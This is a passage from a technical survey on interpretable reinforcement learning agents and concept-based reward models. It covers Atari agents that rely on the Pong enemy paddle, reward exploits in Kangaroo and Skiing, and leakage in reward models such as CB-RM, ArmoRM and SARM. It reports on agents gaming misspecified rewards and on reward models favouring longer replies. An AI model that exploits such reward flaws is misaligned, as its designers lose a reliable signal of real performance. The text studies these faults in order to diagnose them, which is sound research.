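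They then found out why this works by looking at how the enemy moves. The game makes the enemy paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6 percent, so an agent that lines up with the enemy is usually in line with the ball too. The correlation may be somewhat lower when a good agent plays, since it wins points by hitting balls the enemy fails to reach.

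Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely more on the enemy than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. That explanation fits the deep agents better than the SCoBots, whose object positions came from the console's memory.

People often check what an agent pays attention to with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. For deep agents playing Pong, the maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, so there was no sign of a problem. The maps may have been accurate, since they show which objects matter to a decision but not how the agent uses them.

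Delfosse and colleagues tested their suspicion on two altered versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In one, the enemy is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, the "lazy enemy" stops moving once it has returned the ball. With the enemy invisible, both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots dropped to the level of random play.

The lazy enemy is the cleaner test because removing the enemy also gives the agent an unfamiliar input. A lazy enemy stays visible at a height it could normally have, and only its usual relationship to the ball changes.

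Deleting the enemy from the list of objects fixed the problem. The resulting agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play against the invisible enemy. Any agent that can play without receiving the enemy's position can also play when the enemy is invisible, because its input is the same. The normal score is more informative because it shows that the agents didn't need the enemy's position to win. They won with steep shots that were hard for the enemy to catch. In a game where the opponent's position matters more, deleting it could lower the score.

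Deleting the whole object was also safer than deleting only the distance between the paddles. In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor. Decision trees got worse in six of the nine games, but neural networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest, because a network can compute distances from positions. A network can therefore presumably reconstruct "distance to enemy" if a designer deletes it but leaves both positions in the list.

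Delfosse and colleagues also addressed the problem by giving the agent extra reward for staying level with the ball, and report that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy. The reward also sped up early learning. An untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

### Why the Pong case is not evidence about leakage

The enemy's height was a correctly scored concept that the agent misused, like the knee swelling in the opening section. Inspection worked, since people noticed the cue by its name and deleted it, but there was no leakage. The score carried information about the ball only because the enemy's true height does.

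SCoBots also had little opportunity for concept leakage, because their object positions came from the console's memory and their relations from fixed formulas. Training on reward could not add extra information to either. The Pong result is therefore weak evidence of how well inspection would work with a learned encoder. If such an encoder had included the ball's height in the score for the agent's own paddle, the tree would have appeared to use a harmless concept, and deleting the enemy would not have removed the hidden information.

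Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect object detection by making the extractor miss objects 5 percent of the time and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. These agents used neural networks as decision heads, so the result may not hold for trees. The test also doesn't bear on leakage, because random noise only removes information from a score, whereas leakage adds it. Real detectors make systematic errors too, and Delfosse and colleagues report that performance drops when a detector trained without labels replaces OCAtari at test time.

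A different problem is that the decision tree explains only its own decisions, not those of the network it imitates. In ordinary Pong, the heights of the ball and the enemy are almost interchangeable. If the network followed the ball, a tree could copy most of its actions by following the enemy, and VIPER would have little basis for selecting one cue over the other. If instead the tree appeared to follow the ball while the network followed the enemy, someone who read the tree but deployed the network could be falsely reassured. The safe options are to deploy the tree or to test the network separately on altered games.

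The same correlation caused an error in COMET, a program designed to recover a game's causal rules by fitting equations to the console's memory. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) present it in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. In Pong, COMET correctly found where the game stores the ball's speed, but it also produced a rule that the enemy moves at the ball's speed. That rule is simpler than the real one and fits almost every frame. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the enemy's movement changes with it. They also point out that describing a game in terms of objects does not by itself remove such correlations, which may explain why the unguided SCoBots relied on this one.

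### Adding reward in Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in the long run, so agents tend to learn that instead. Deleting a concept would not help here, because the fault lies in the game's reward. Delfosse and colleagues instead used the concepts to add a reward of their own,

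R = Σᵢ αᵢ · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the value of a concept and αᵢ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The paper describes the extra reward in Kangaroo as based on the distance to the joey. More specifically, the published code rewards moving left on some floors and right on others, with a smaller reward for moving up, so the designers in effect wrote the route into the reward. The guided SCoBots completed the level every time, unlike the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots. The unguided SCoBots still scored 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, so one could not tell from the score alone that they were ignoring the goal.

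A later experiment shows that an agent with a high score in this game can fail at an easier version of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a deep PPO agent for 200 million frames, ten times as long, and it scored 13,525. When they removed the monkeys and coconuts, leaving a safe path to the joey, the same agent scored zero.

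In Skiing, the feedback comes too late. The agent loses points for every second it takes, and it gets feedback on how many gates it passed only at the end of the run. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did worse than random play. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for the agent's horizontal position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. After they added a second reward for speed, the guided SCoBots scored −6,530. Delfosse and colleagues call this human-level, though it covers about 83 percent of the gap between the random and human scores.

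The agent that stayed between two flags shows that a reward can be bad even when its concepts are clearly named and correctly measured. The names still made the fault easy to diagnose, because anyone could see that the formula rewarded position but not movement.

### Later tests on altered games

HackAtari has since grown to more than 224 variants of at least 33 games. Atari's source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes numbers in the console's memory during play. To make the enemy lazy, for example, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and resets the enemy's height to its previous value whenever the ball is heading toward the player.

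Most variants make a game easier or change only its appearance. This matters because an agent may fail on a harder game simply because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues tested the variants' difficulty with about 130 people, who each practiced one of 15 games and then played both the original and a variant. People did better on the variant in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze.

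The deep agents did much worse on most of these variants. Even the most robust of them, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15. Across a larger set of 17 games, their overall drop was 20 percent, the smallest of any agent tested. Color changes hardly affected the object-based agents, which is unsurprising because they receive a list of positions. But most changes to how a game plays caused large drops in score for every object-based agent, including SCoBots.

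The 20 percent figure probably makes SCoBots look more robust than they are, because they started from low scores in some games, and an agent that has barely learned a game has less performance to lose when the game changes. In unaltered Breakout, the two agents that received object lists, one of them a SCoBot, scored below 40, while the deep PPO agent scored 391. In Asterix, they scored below 900, while the deep PPO agent scored 8,588.

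Two other papers compared ways of presenting Pong to the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) kept the image but blacked out everything except the objects. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) used object lists but measured positions from the agent's own paddle instead of from the corner of the screen. The table shows some of their results, along with results for two deep agents from the study with human players. A dash means the study did not report that combination.

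| Study | What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy | Invisible enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blüml and colleagues, human comparison | Full image, PPO | 18 | −15 | – |
| | Full image, IMPALA | 9 | 6 | – |
| Blüml and colleagues, blacked-out images | Full image | 21 | −4 | – |
| | Image with only the objects | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| | Object list | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | Full image | 17 | – | 17 |
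| | Object list, screen positions | 18 | – | −19 |
| | Object list, positions relative to own paddle | 18 | – | 18 |

The agents with ordinary object lists did worst. They played as well as the others in the normal game but lost almost every point when the enemy changed. Naming the objects did not make these agents rely on the right one. In SCoBots, the benefit came from a person reading the tree and deleting the enemy.

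An agent can also avoid the cue without named concepts. The agent that saw an image with only the objects kept almost its full score, even though the enemy was still in the picture during training. Blüml and colleagues suggest this is because image networks compare nearby pixels first, which favors the ball as it meets the agent's paddle over an enemy on the far side of the screen. They conclude that solving Pong's problem does not require symbolic object lists. But in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, changing how the cars behave still caused large drops in score.

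Relative positions are a less certain remedy. They worked for Derstroff and colleagues, but the original SCoBot tree failed even though it also used a relative position, the distance between the paddles. The ordinary image agent of Derstroff and colleagues also scored 17 against an invisible enemy, whereas that of Delfosse and colleagues dropped to the level of random play. Whether an image agent picks up the cue seems to depend on the details of training, so the 2024 Pong result should not be generalized to all deep agents.

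Derstroff and colleagues tested their agents on one HackAtari variant of each of ten games. Agents given screen positions lost 30 or 62 percent of their performance, depending on the type of network. Agents given relative positions lost 4 or 7 percent, about the same as the image agent, which lost 7 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, even the agents that had scored above 2,000 in the original maze all scored below 500 in a different one. Delfosse and colleagues had already noted that their object concepts do not cover mazes.

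HackAtari can only change what the console stores in memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that lets researchers change the rules, graphics and reward directly. An agent that receives object lists can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one GPU. In tests on 15 of these games, standard PPO agents again performed worse on most variants, including simplified ones. *JAXtari* notes that a variant can also change the goal or the best strategy, in which case a lower score is not evidence of a shortcut.

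## Building a reward model from named concepts

The Atari agents' concepts came from the console's memory, but no memory location stores how helpful a reply is. Designers of reward models instead have to train an encoder on labels, prompt a language model for scores, or search a neural network's activity for something that resembles the concept. The method they choose affects what a score named "helpful" measures.

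### One comparison worked by hand

Suppose a reward model scores each reply from 0 to 10 on three concepts, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds up the results. It compares two replies to the same prompt:

| | Helpful (weight 0.5) | Correct (weight 0.3) | Verbose (weight −0.2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.0 + 2.7 − 1.4 = 5.3 |
| Reply B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 4.9 |

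By the Bradley-Terry rule, A beats B with probability σ(5.3 − 4.9) = 0.60. A's 0.4-point lead comes from gaining 0.5 points on B for helpfulness and 0.9 for correctness, then losing 1.0 for verbosity.

Now suppose that A is no more helpful than before, but its length alone adds a point to its helpfulness score. Its reward rises to 5.8 and its chance of winning to 0.71. Someone who reads the breakdown sees only that A was scored as more helpful and that verbosity has a weight of −0.2. They conclude that the model penalizes long replies, although the higher helpfulness score offsets half of A's penalty. If length added two points, it would offset the whole penalty.

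The encoder may add the extra point even though the labels don't, which is concept leakage. Or the labelers may have rated long replies as more helpful. In that case the score matches its label, so this isn't leakage by the definitions in the opening section, and comparing scores with labels won't reveal the extra point.

People's ratings show signs of the second problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the overall rating, and replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, and replies with lists and headings as more helpful. The associations with these named qualities were small, and they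 may not all be errors, since a longer reply may be more informative. But an encoder trained on such ratings would probably learn some of these associations.

### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the design of Koh and colleagues to reward models. Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, or CB-RM, has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. It computes a reward in four steps:

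1. The language model Llama-2 7B turns the prompt x and the reply y into a long list of numbers.
2. A small network turns that list into ten concept scores, c(x, y).
3. A second small network, the *gate*, reads only the prompt and returns ten weights, w(x).
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores:

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) cₖ(x, y).

The weights depend on the prompt because different qualities matter for different requests. Safety should count for more when answering a question about mixing medicines than when fixing a spreadsheet formula.

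Each concept score is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean μₖ for the model's best estimate and a variance σₖ² for its uncertainty. When the model compares two replies y and y′, it treats their scores as independent, so the difference between them is another Gaussian:

Δcₖ ~ N(μₖ(x, y) − μₖ(x, y′), σₖ²(x, y) + σₖ²(x, y′)).

If two replies have mean helpfulness scores of 1.2 and 0.7, with variances of 0.3 and 0.1, the difference between their scores has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.4. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.63, so the model predicts that the first reply is probably more helpful, but with considerable uncertainty.

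The concept labels are comparisons too. The labeler decides which of two replies is more honest, rather than rating each reply's honesty from 0 to 10. Comparisons are often easier to make, but the model learns only about differences from them, as it does from overall preferences. A score of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and a reader can't compare it with a score for a different prompt. There is also no true value to insert in an intervention, so Laguna and colleagues set the concept's score to a fixed high or low value, much as Koh and colleagues had to do with their bird models.

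The model is trained jointly on the preference loss and the concept loss, weighted equally by default. The preference data can therefore change the concept scores directly, which is one known cause of leakage.

### Choosing which concept labels to buy

Labelling 50,000 pairs of replies on ten concepts would take half a million labels. Laguna and colleagues reduce this number with *active learning*, in which the model starts with a few labels and a rule selects which ones to collect next. Each label answers one question about one pair, such as "which reply is more coherent?", so it is finer-grained than a label in LICORICE, which covers every concept in a state. After each new batch of labels, the model trains again on a store of up to 32,000 examples, and the oldest examples are removed first.

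They compare four rules.

**Random choice** selects pairs and concepts with equal probability and is the baseline.

**Concept variance** selects the labels about which the model is least certain, measured by the variance of Δcₖ.

**Concept-weighted influence** also considers whether a concept affects the outcome. If Δr is the difference in reward between the two replies and Δr⁽ᵏ⁾ is that difference after an intervention on concept k, the rule selects the labels with the largest value of

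|Δr − Δr⁽ᵏ⁾| + 0.1 · Var(Δcₖ).

In the example with replies A and B, suppose the intervention gives both replies the same score on one concept. The first term is then 0.5 if that concept is helpfulness, 0.9 if it is correctness and 1.0 if it is verbosity. With equal variances, the rule would select the verbosity label first.

**Expected information gain** selects the labels that should teach the model the most. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The rule draws several predictions p from the model for the same label and computes

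gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Suppose one draw gives a 90 percent chance that the first reply is more honest, and another gives 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each draw alone has an entropy of only 0.47. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the draws are confident and contradict each other, so a label would settle something. If both draws give 50 percent, the gain is zero. The model then expects the label to be a coin toss, and buying it would teach little. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative. The order here is the standard one.)

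A large variance can mean that the model has more to learn or that the two replies are nearly equal on that concept. This ambiguity may explain why the variance rule did badly in the experiment.

### What the UltraFeedback experiment tested

The experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four replies drawn from a pool of 17 language models. Laguna and colleagues trained on 70 percent of it and ran each rule five times. Expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, followed by concept-weighted influence, while the variance rule made no significant difference. All four rules were about equally accurate at predicting the overall preference. The paper reports these results only as curves, so we can rank the rules but can't say exactly how far apart they are.

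Laguna and colleagues count the unchanged preference accuracy as a success, since the concepts improved without reducing it. The result also means that preference accuracy is a poor check on the concepts, because models that predicted preferences about equally well differed in how well their scores matched the concept labels. Similarly, when LICORICE played Pong, the encoder's errors did not show up in the reward.

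GPT-4o scored the concepts in this experiment, although one caption in the paper describes the scores as human-annotated. For each pair of replies, it gave every concept a number from 0 (the first reply was clearly better) to 1 (the second was clearly better). Laguna and colleagues then computed the overall preferences as a linear combination of these scores, so the experiment used no human labels.

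This makes the test easy. The preferences depend only on the ten concepts, so the concept list is complete by construction, whereas people's preferences also depend on unlisted qualities. If the concepts were combined the same way for every prompt, as the description suggests, there was also no variation in their importance for the gate to learn. The experiment compares the four rules only with one another, not with an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

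Labels from a language model may also show the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises every separate rating. If GPT-4o marked a reply as more honest, more coherent and safer because it judged the reply good overall, the ten concept labels would partly measure that one judgment. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the scores that language models and trained people gave to separate traits of student essays. The models showed clearly more halo than one group of human raters and about as much as another, though the measure depended heavily on calibration. One precaution is to request a separate judgment for each criterion, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by default.

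Another option is to ask people for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people watch two clips of an agent moving toward a goal, choose the better one and label why they chose it. These reasons then help train the reward model. The concept labels at least come from the people whose preferences the model is supposed to learn, though this doesn't remove the halo effect.

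The "information leakage" mentioned in the paper is a different problem from concept leakage. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Llama-2 with Llama-3 8B, the model's internal representations already correlated strongly with the concepts, and collecting more labels barely helped. They suspect data leakage, meaning that Llama-3 had seen UltraFeedback during its own training. Llama-2 could not have seen it because it was released before the dataset. The experiment also can't rule out that Llama-3 is simply the better language model. They mention concept leakage separately, as a known weakness of bottleneck models, but don't measure it in CB-RM.

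### ArmoRM and its verbosity correction

A year earlier, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had presented ArmoRM, a model of almost the same form. ArmoRM scores a reply on 19 named objectives and combines the scores with weights that a gate computes from the prompt. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The 19 objectives come from several existing datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Both datasets include a "helpfulness" rating, but Wang and colleagues kept the two as separate objectives because the raters had followed different instructions. Anyone interpreting a helpfulness score from ArmoRM therefore has to know which raters' definition it reflects.

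Wang and colleagues train their model in stages, which is closer to the sequential scheme of Koh and colleagues than to CB-RM's joint training. They start with a Llama-3 8B network that others had already trained as an ordinary reward model, and freeze it. They then fit a linear regression from the network's activations to the ratings, skipping any that are missing for a reply. Finally, they train the gate on preference pairs. The preference loss in this last stage can't change the concept scores, but the preference loss used to train the original reward model had already shaped the activations used to compute them.

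They then ran into the problem from the worked example: most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Their remedy subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each objective,

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose,

with λᵢ chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This removes the average relationship in that dataset. Length can still raise a score for some kinds of prompt and lower it for others, and where longer replies really are more helpful, the correction removes a legitimate difference.

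The correction also changes how to read the model. If g(x) stands for the gate's weights, the reward is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) rᵢ − [Σᵢ gᵢ(x) λᵢ] · r_verbose.

Suppose the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness, with λ equal to 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Verbosity then has a weight of −0.26, although the gate's output shows it as zero. An explanation of the reward has to include this term.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two replies. The ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Naming the objectives evidently did not prevent a good result. But ArmoRM had also learned from additional ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that naming the objectives caused the improvement.

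Later work raises doubts about how distinct the named scores are. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, used ArmoRM to score a language model's replies to 400 prompts. Its helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.98, so either score adds almost no information to the other. Some of this overlap exists in the qualities themselves, since HelpSteer's human ratings for the two favored different replies in only 2.7 percent of pairs.

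Tsoi and Dönmez also scored models that produced very long, repetitive replies. When they blocked the repetition, the replies became about half as long, and in the tests based on UltraFeedback the scores for helpfulness and for qualities such as truthfulness rose by 0.10 to 0.15. This is what one would expect if the truthfulness score also reflected repetition, but it doesn't prove leakage, because the new replies were different texts and may have been more truthful.

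*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the internal directions that represent four qualities in ArmoRM. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In an ordinary reward model, the range was 0.53 to 0.92. ArmoRM separates some qualities more than the ordinary model does, but it represents others in nearly the same direction.

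### Asking a language model for the scores

*Compositional preference models* get concept scores by prompting a language model instead of training a concept encoder. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote a question for each of 13 features, such as whether a reply is specific enough or factually correct, and had a language model answer with a number from 1 to 10. They added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature. A logistic regression on pairs of replies then gives each feature one weight, which is the same for every prompt. Rubric rewards, which sum a language model's scores on written criteria, have a similar structure.

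The preference data determine only the 14 weights, so they can't add information to the scores. The scores can still reflect whatever the language model associates with a word like "helpful", including length. Giving length its own weight should absorb part of that effect, because the regression can then account for length directly.

The weights are easy to read but hard to interpret. Go and colleagues fitted them to the same dataset of conversations twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL:

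| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5-XL scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Although the preferences were the same, readability has a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in the other. Go and colleagues found that most of the features were positively correlated, and a regression can divide weight among correlated features in many ways while making nearly the same predictions. The two language models may also interpret "readable" differently. So a negative weight on readability is not good evidence that people dislike readable replies.

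To compare reward models, Go and colleagues used each one to pick the best of 16 replies and asked the language model Claude 2 whether the pick was better than a random reply. On the conversation dataset, the compositional model's picks, based on Flan-T5-XL scores, won 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. Picks based on a single question about helpfulness won 71 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of 74 percent, so most of the advantage doesn't come from splitting the judgment into features. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small to train an ordinary reward model well, whereas a prompted language model can draw on what it has already learned.

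The compositional models were also more reliable when choosing from more candidates. In another experiment, a separate "gold" reward model supplied the training preferences and then scored the replies that each trained model picked from up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the average scores from the compositional model and the gold model rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on both datasets. For the ordinary model, the correlation was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. The compositional model has only 14 adjustable weights, so it is less able to fit quirks of its training data.

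### Finding features first and naming them later

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that starts without a list of concepts. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea.

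Zhang and colleagues first train the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model as it reads ordinary web text. They then discard the layers above, freeze the autoencoder's encoder and attach a linear decision head, so the reward is a weighted sum of feature activations. They train the head and the remaining Llama layers on preference pairs. After this training, they collect passages that activate each feature and ask GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common.

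Some of the descriptions seem apt. A feature that GPT-4o linked to harmful advice has a negative weight, and one linked to privacy and ethics has a positive weight. Other descriptions fit only loosely. The "derogatory and offensive" feature responds to a mild joke about three tourists in a bar, and the same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match the concepts people want.

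SARM's training also does nothing to keep the features' meanings fixed. The encoder is frozen, but the layers that feed it keep learning from preferences, so what activates a feature can change. SARM uses only the preference loss, whereas CB-RM's joint training includes a concept loss that pulls each score toward its label.

As a test of control, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards for good replies to safety prompts rose, and other rewards hardly changed. Since the head is linear, changing one weight can only affect replies that activate that feature. The result therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on good replies to safety prompts, but not that safety is the only thing those replies have in common.

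SARM's best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features help with prediction, but this doesn't establish that their names are right.

Two related methods use sparse autoencoders differently. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features most closely tied to a preference and trains a single reward head on them. In a test of truthfulness, only four of its top ten features directly concerned whether a statement was correct. *SteerRM* (2026) leaves an existing reward model unchanged but suppresses features linked to formatting when the model scores a reply.

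### Paths around the named scores

The four models differ in what ties the scores to their names and in whether the input can affect the reward by another path.

| Model | Concepts | What supervises the scores | Path around the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-RM | 10, chosen in advance | GPT-4o's pairwise labels, plus preferences through joint training | The prompt, through the weights |
| ArmoRM | 19, from existing datasets | Ratings by people and GPT-4, on a network already trained on preferences | The prompt, through the weights |
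| Compositional preference model | 13 chosen in advance, plus length | No labels; a language model answers written questions | None |
| SARM | Tens of thousands, named afterwards | No concept labels; preferences alter the layers below the features | None |

In the version of SARM built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the settings work out to 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for any reply. The values of those features can carry a large part of what the layer contains, even without another path for information, so we can conclude little about SARM from the absence of such a path.

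In CB-RM and ArmoRM, the gate lets the prompt affect the reward without going through the concept scores. The gate doesn't take the reply as input, so two replies to the same prompt always get the same weights, and a reply's length or tone can affect the comparison only through the concept scores.

The gate can still make a leaky score more harmful. Suppose the helpfulness score partly encodes length, and people prefer long answers to history questions and short ones to arithmetic questions. Training would then favor a high weight on helpfulness for history and a low one for arithmetic. A reader would see a higher weight on helpfulness for history questions, which sounds reasonable, but the gate has learned when to reward length. A flexible gate can also compensate for badly named scores, because for any pair of replies whose scores differ at all, some set of weights gives the preferred reply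 the higher reward. ArmoRM limits this by not allowing negative weights, so the preferred reply has to be ahead on at least one adjusted score.

This is an inference from how the models work. Wang and colleagues came closest to checking it when they measured how strongly each objective correlated with verbosity. But they applied the same correction to all prompts, and a gate that responds to the prompt could use any correlation that remains within each kind of question.

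## How extra information gets into concept scores

A helpfulness score can encode length even if every label is right and the encoder never trains on the final output. The first demonstrations of leakage, in 2021, used image classifiers and small artificial datasets. Later experiments on the same kinds of data revealed other causes, and several can operate in one model.

### Soft scores

A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit of information. A score with two decimals can take 101 values between 0.00 and 1.00, so it holds up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Ten such scores can hold about 67 bits, while ten labels can hold only 10. The labels don't determine what the scores' extra capacity holds, and it may hold nothing useful.

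Mahinpei and colleagues showed that useful extra information gets into concept scores even when training does not reward encoding it. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They trained the encoder on these labels alone, froze it, and trained a decision head on its two scores. This head was right 69 percent of the time, while a head given the labels instead would be right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

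The encoder never saw a 4, so it could not have learned what one looks like. It learned to give every image a low score, but the scores varied. A soft score depends on how far an input lies from the *decision boundary*, where the encoder's answer changes from no to yes. Images on the same side of the boundary get the same label, but their scores still show which ones are closer to it. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

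Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, give a simpler picture. Their data are points on a plane in four clusters, and the concept is whether a point lies in the upper half. If the encoder computes σ(height), the centers of the clusters get these scores:

| Height of cluster | Concept label | Correct output | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
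| −2 | no | no | 0.12 |
| −1 | no | yes | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | no | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.88 |

The concept label doesn't help predict the output, because each label goes with "yes" half the time. But the score identifies the cluster, and therefore the output. With real clusters, which spread out around their centers, Lockhart and colleagues got 86 percent accuracy from soft scores and 50 percent from rounded ones. They also repeated the digit test, this time without 3s and 4s, and got 67 percent from soft scores and 51 percent from hard ones.

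Some of the extra information is the encoder's uncertainty about a concept, which few people would object to including. In another of their datasets, the output depended on whether the concept was ambiguous. Soft scores gave nearly perfect accuracy because they expressed this uncertainty, while rounding them reduced accuracy to 52 percent. This still counts as leakage under the definitions in the opening section, since the labels don't record uncertainty.

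The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In a second artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concept labels predicted the output with 74.5 percent accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9 percent with unbounded scores and 89.5 percent with scores restricted to between 0 and 1. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

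### Missing concepts

Leakage gets worse when the concept list leaves out something the output depends on. To show this, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and made the output "yes" when at least two were positive. The natural concepts are whether each number is positive, but they left out the concept for z and trained a model jointly on the other two.

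They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. We can work out the best AUC that the two remaining labels allow. If both x and y are positive, the output is certainly "yes", and if neither is, it is certainly "no". If exactly one is positive, the output depends on z and is a coin toss. As a result, half of the "yes" cases have two positive labels and half have one, while half of the "no" cases have one positive label and half have none. Pairing a random "yes" case with a random "no" case gives four equally likely combinations:

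| Positive labels, "yes" case | Positive labels, "no" case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | correct order |
| 2 | 1 | correct order |
| 1 | 0 | correct order |
| 1 | 1 | tie |

The AUC is therefore 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 0.875, which is what a network trained on the two true labels achieved. The bottleneck model reached 0.999. (Accuracy tells the same story. The two labels allow at most 75 percent, although the paper puts the limit at about 83 percent, and the bottleneck model exceeded 90 percent.)

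The missing information had gone into the two named scores. Each predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, although z is independent of x and y and the AUC should have been 0.5. The scores still matched their own labels well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Even when all three concepts were on the list, each score predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, so leaving z off the list increased the leakage but was not its only cause.

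Parisini and colleagues tested this more widely by removing concepts from five datasets, two of which contained real photographs, and training models with low, medium and high weight on the concept loss. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the models with missing concepts leaked more. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal outside the laboratory, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

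### Training on the final output

Extra information in the concept scores can lower the task loss, so training an encoder on that loss directly encourages it to include such information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by building models with only one concept each. If the bottleneck worked, each model would predict arthritis severity about as well as someone who knew only the true value of that concept. The table shows the range of errors across the ten single-concept models and the error of a model with all ten concepts.

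| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

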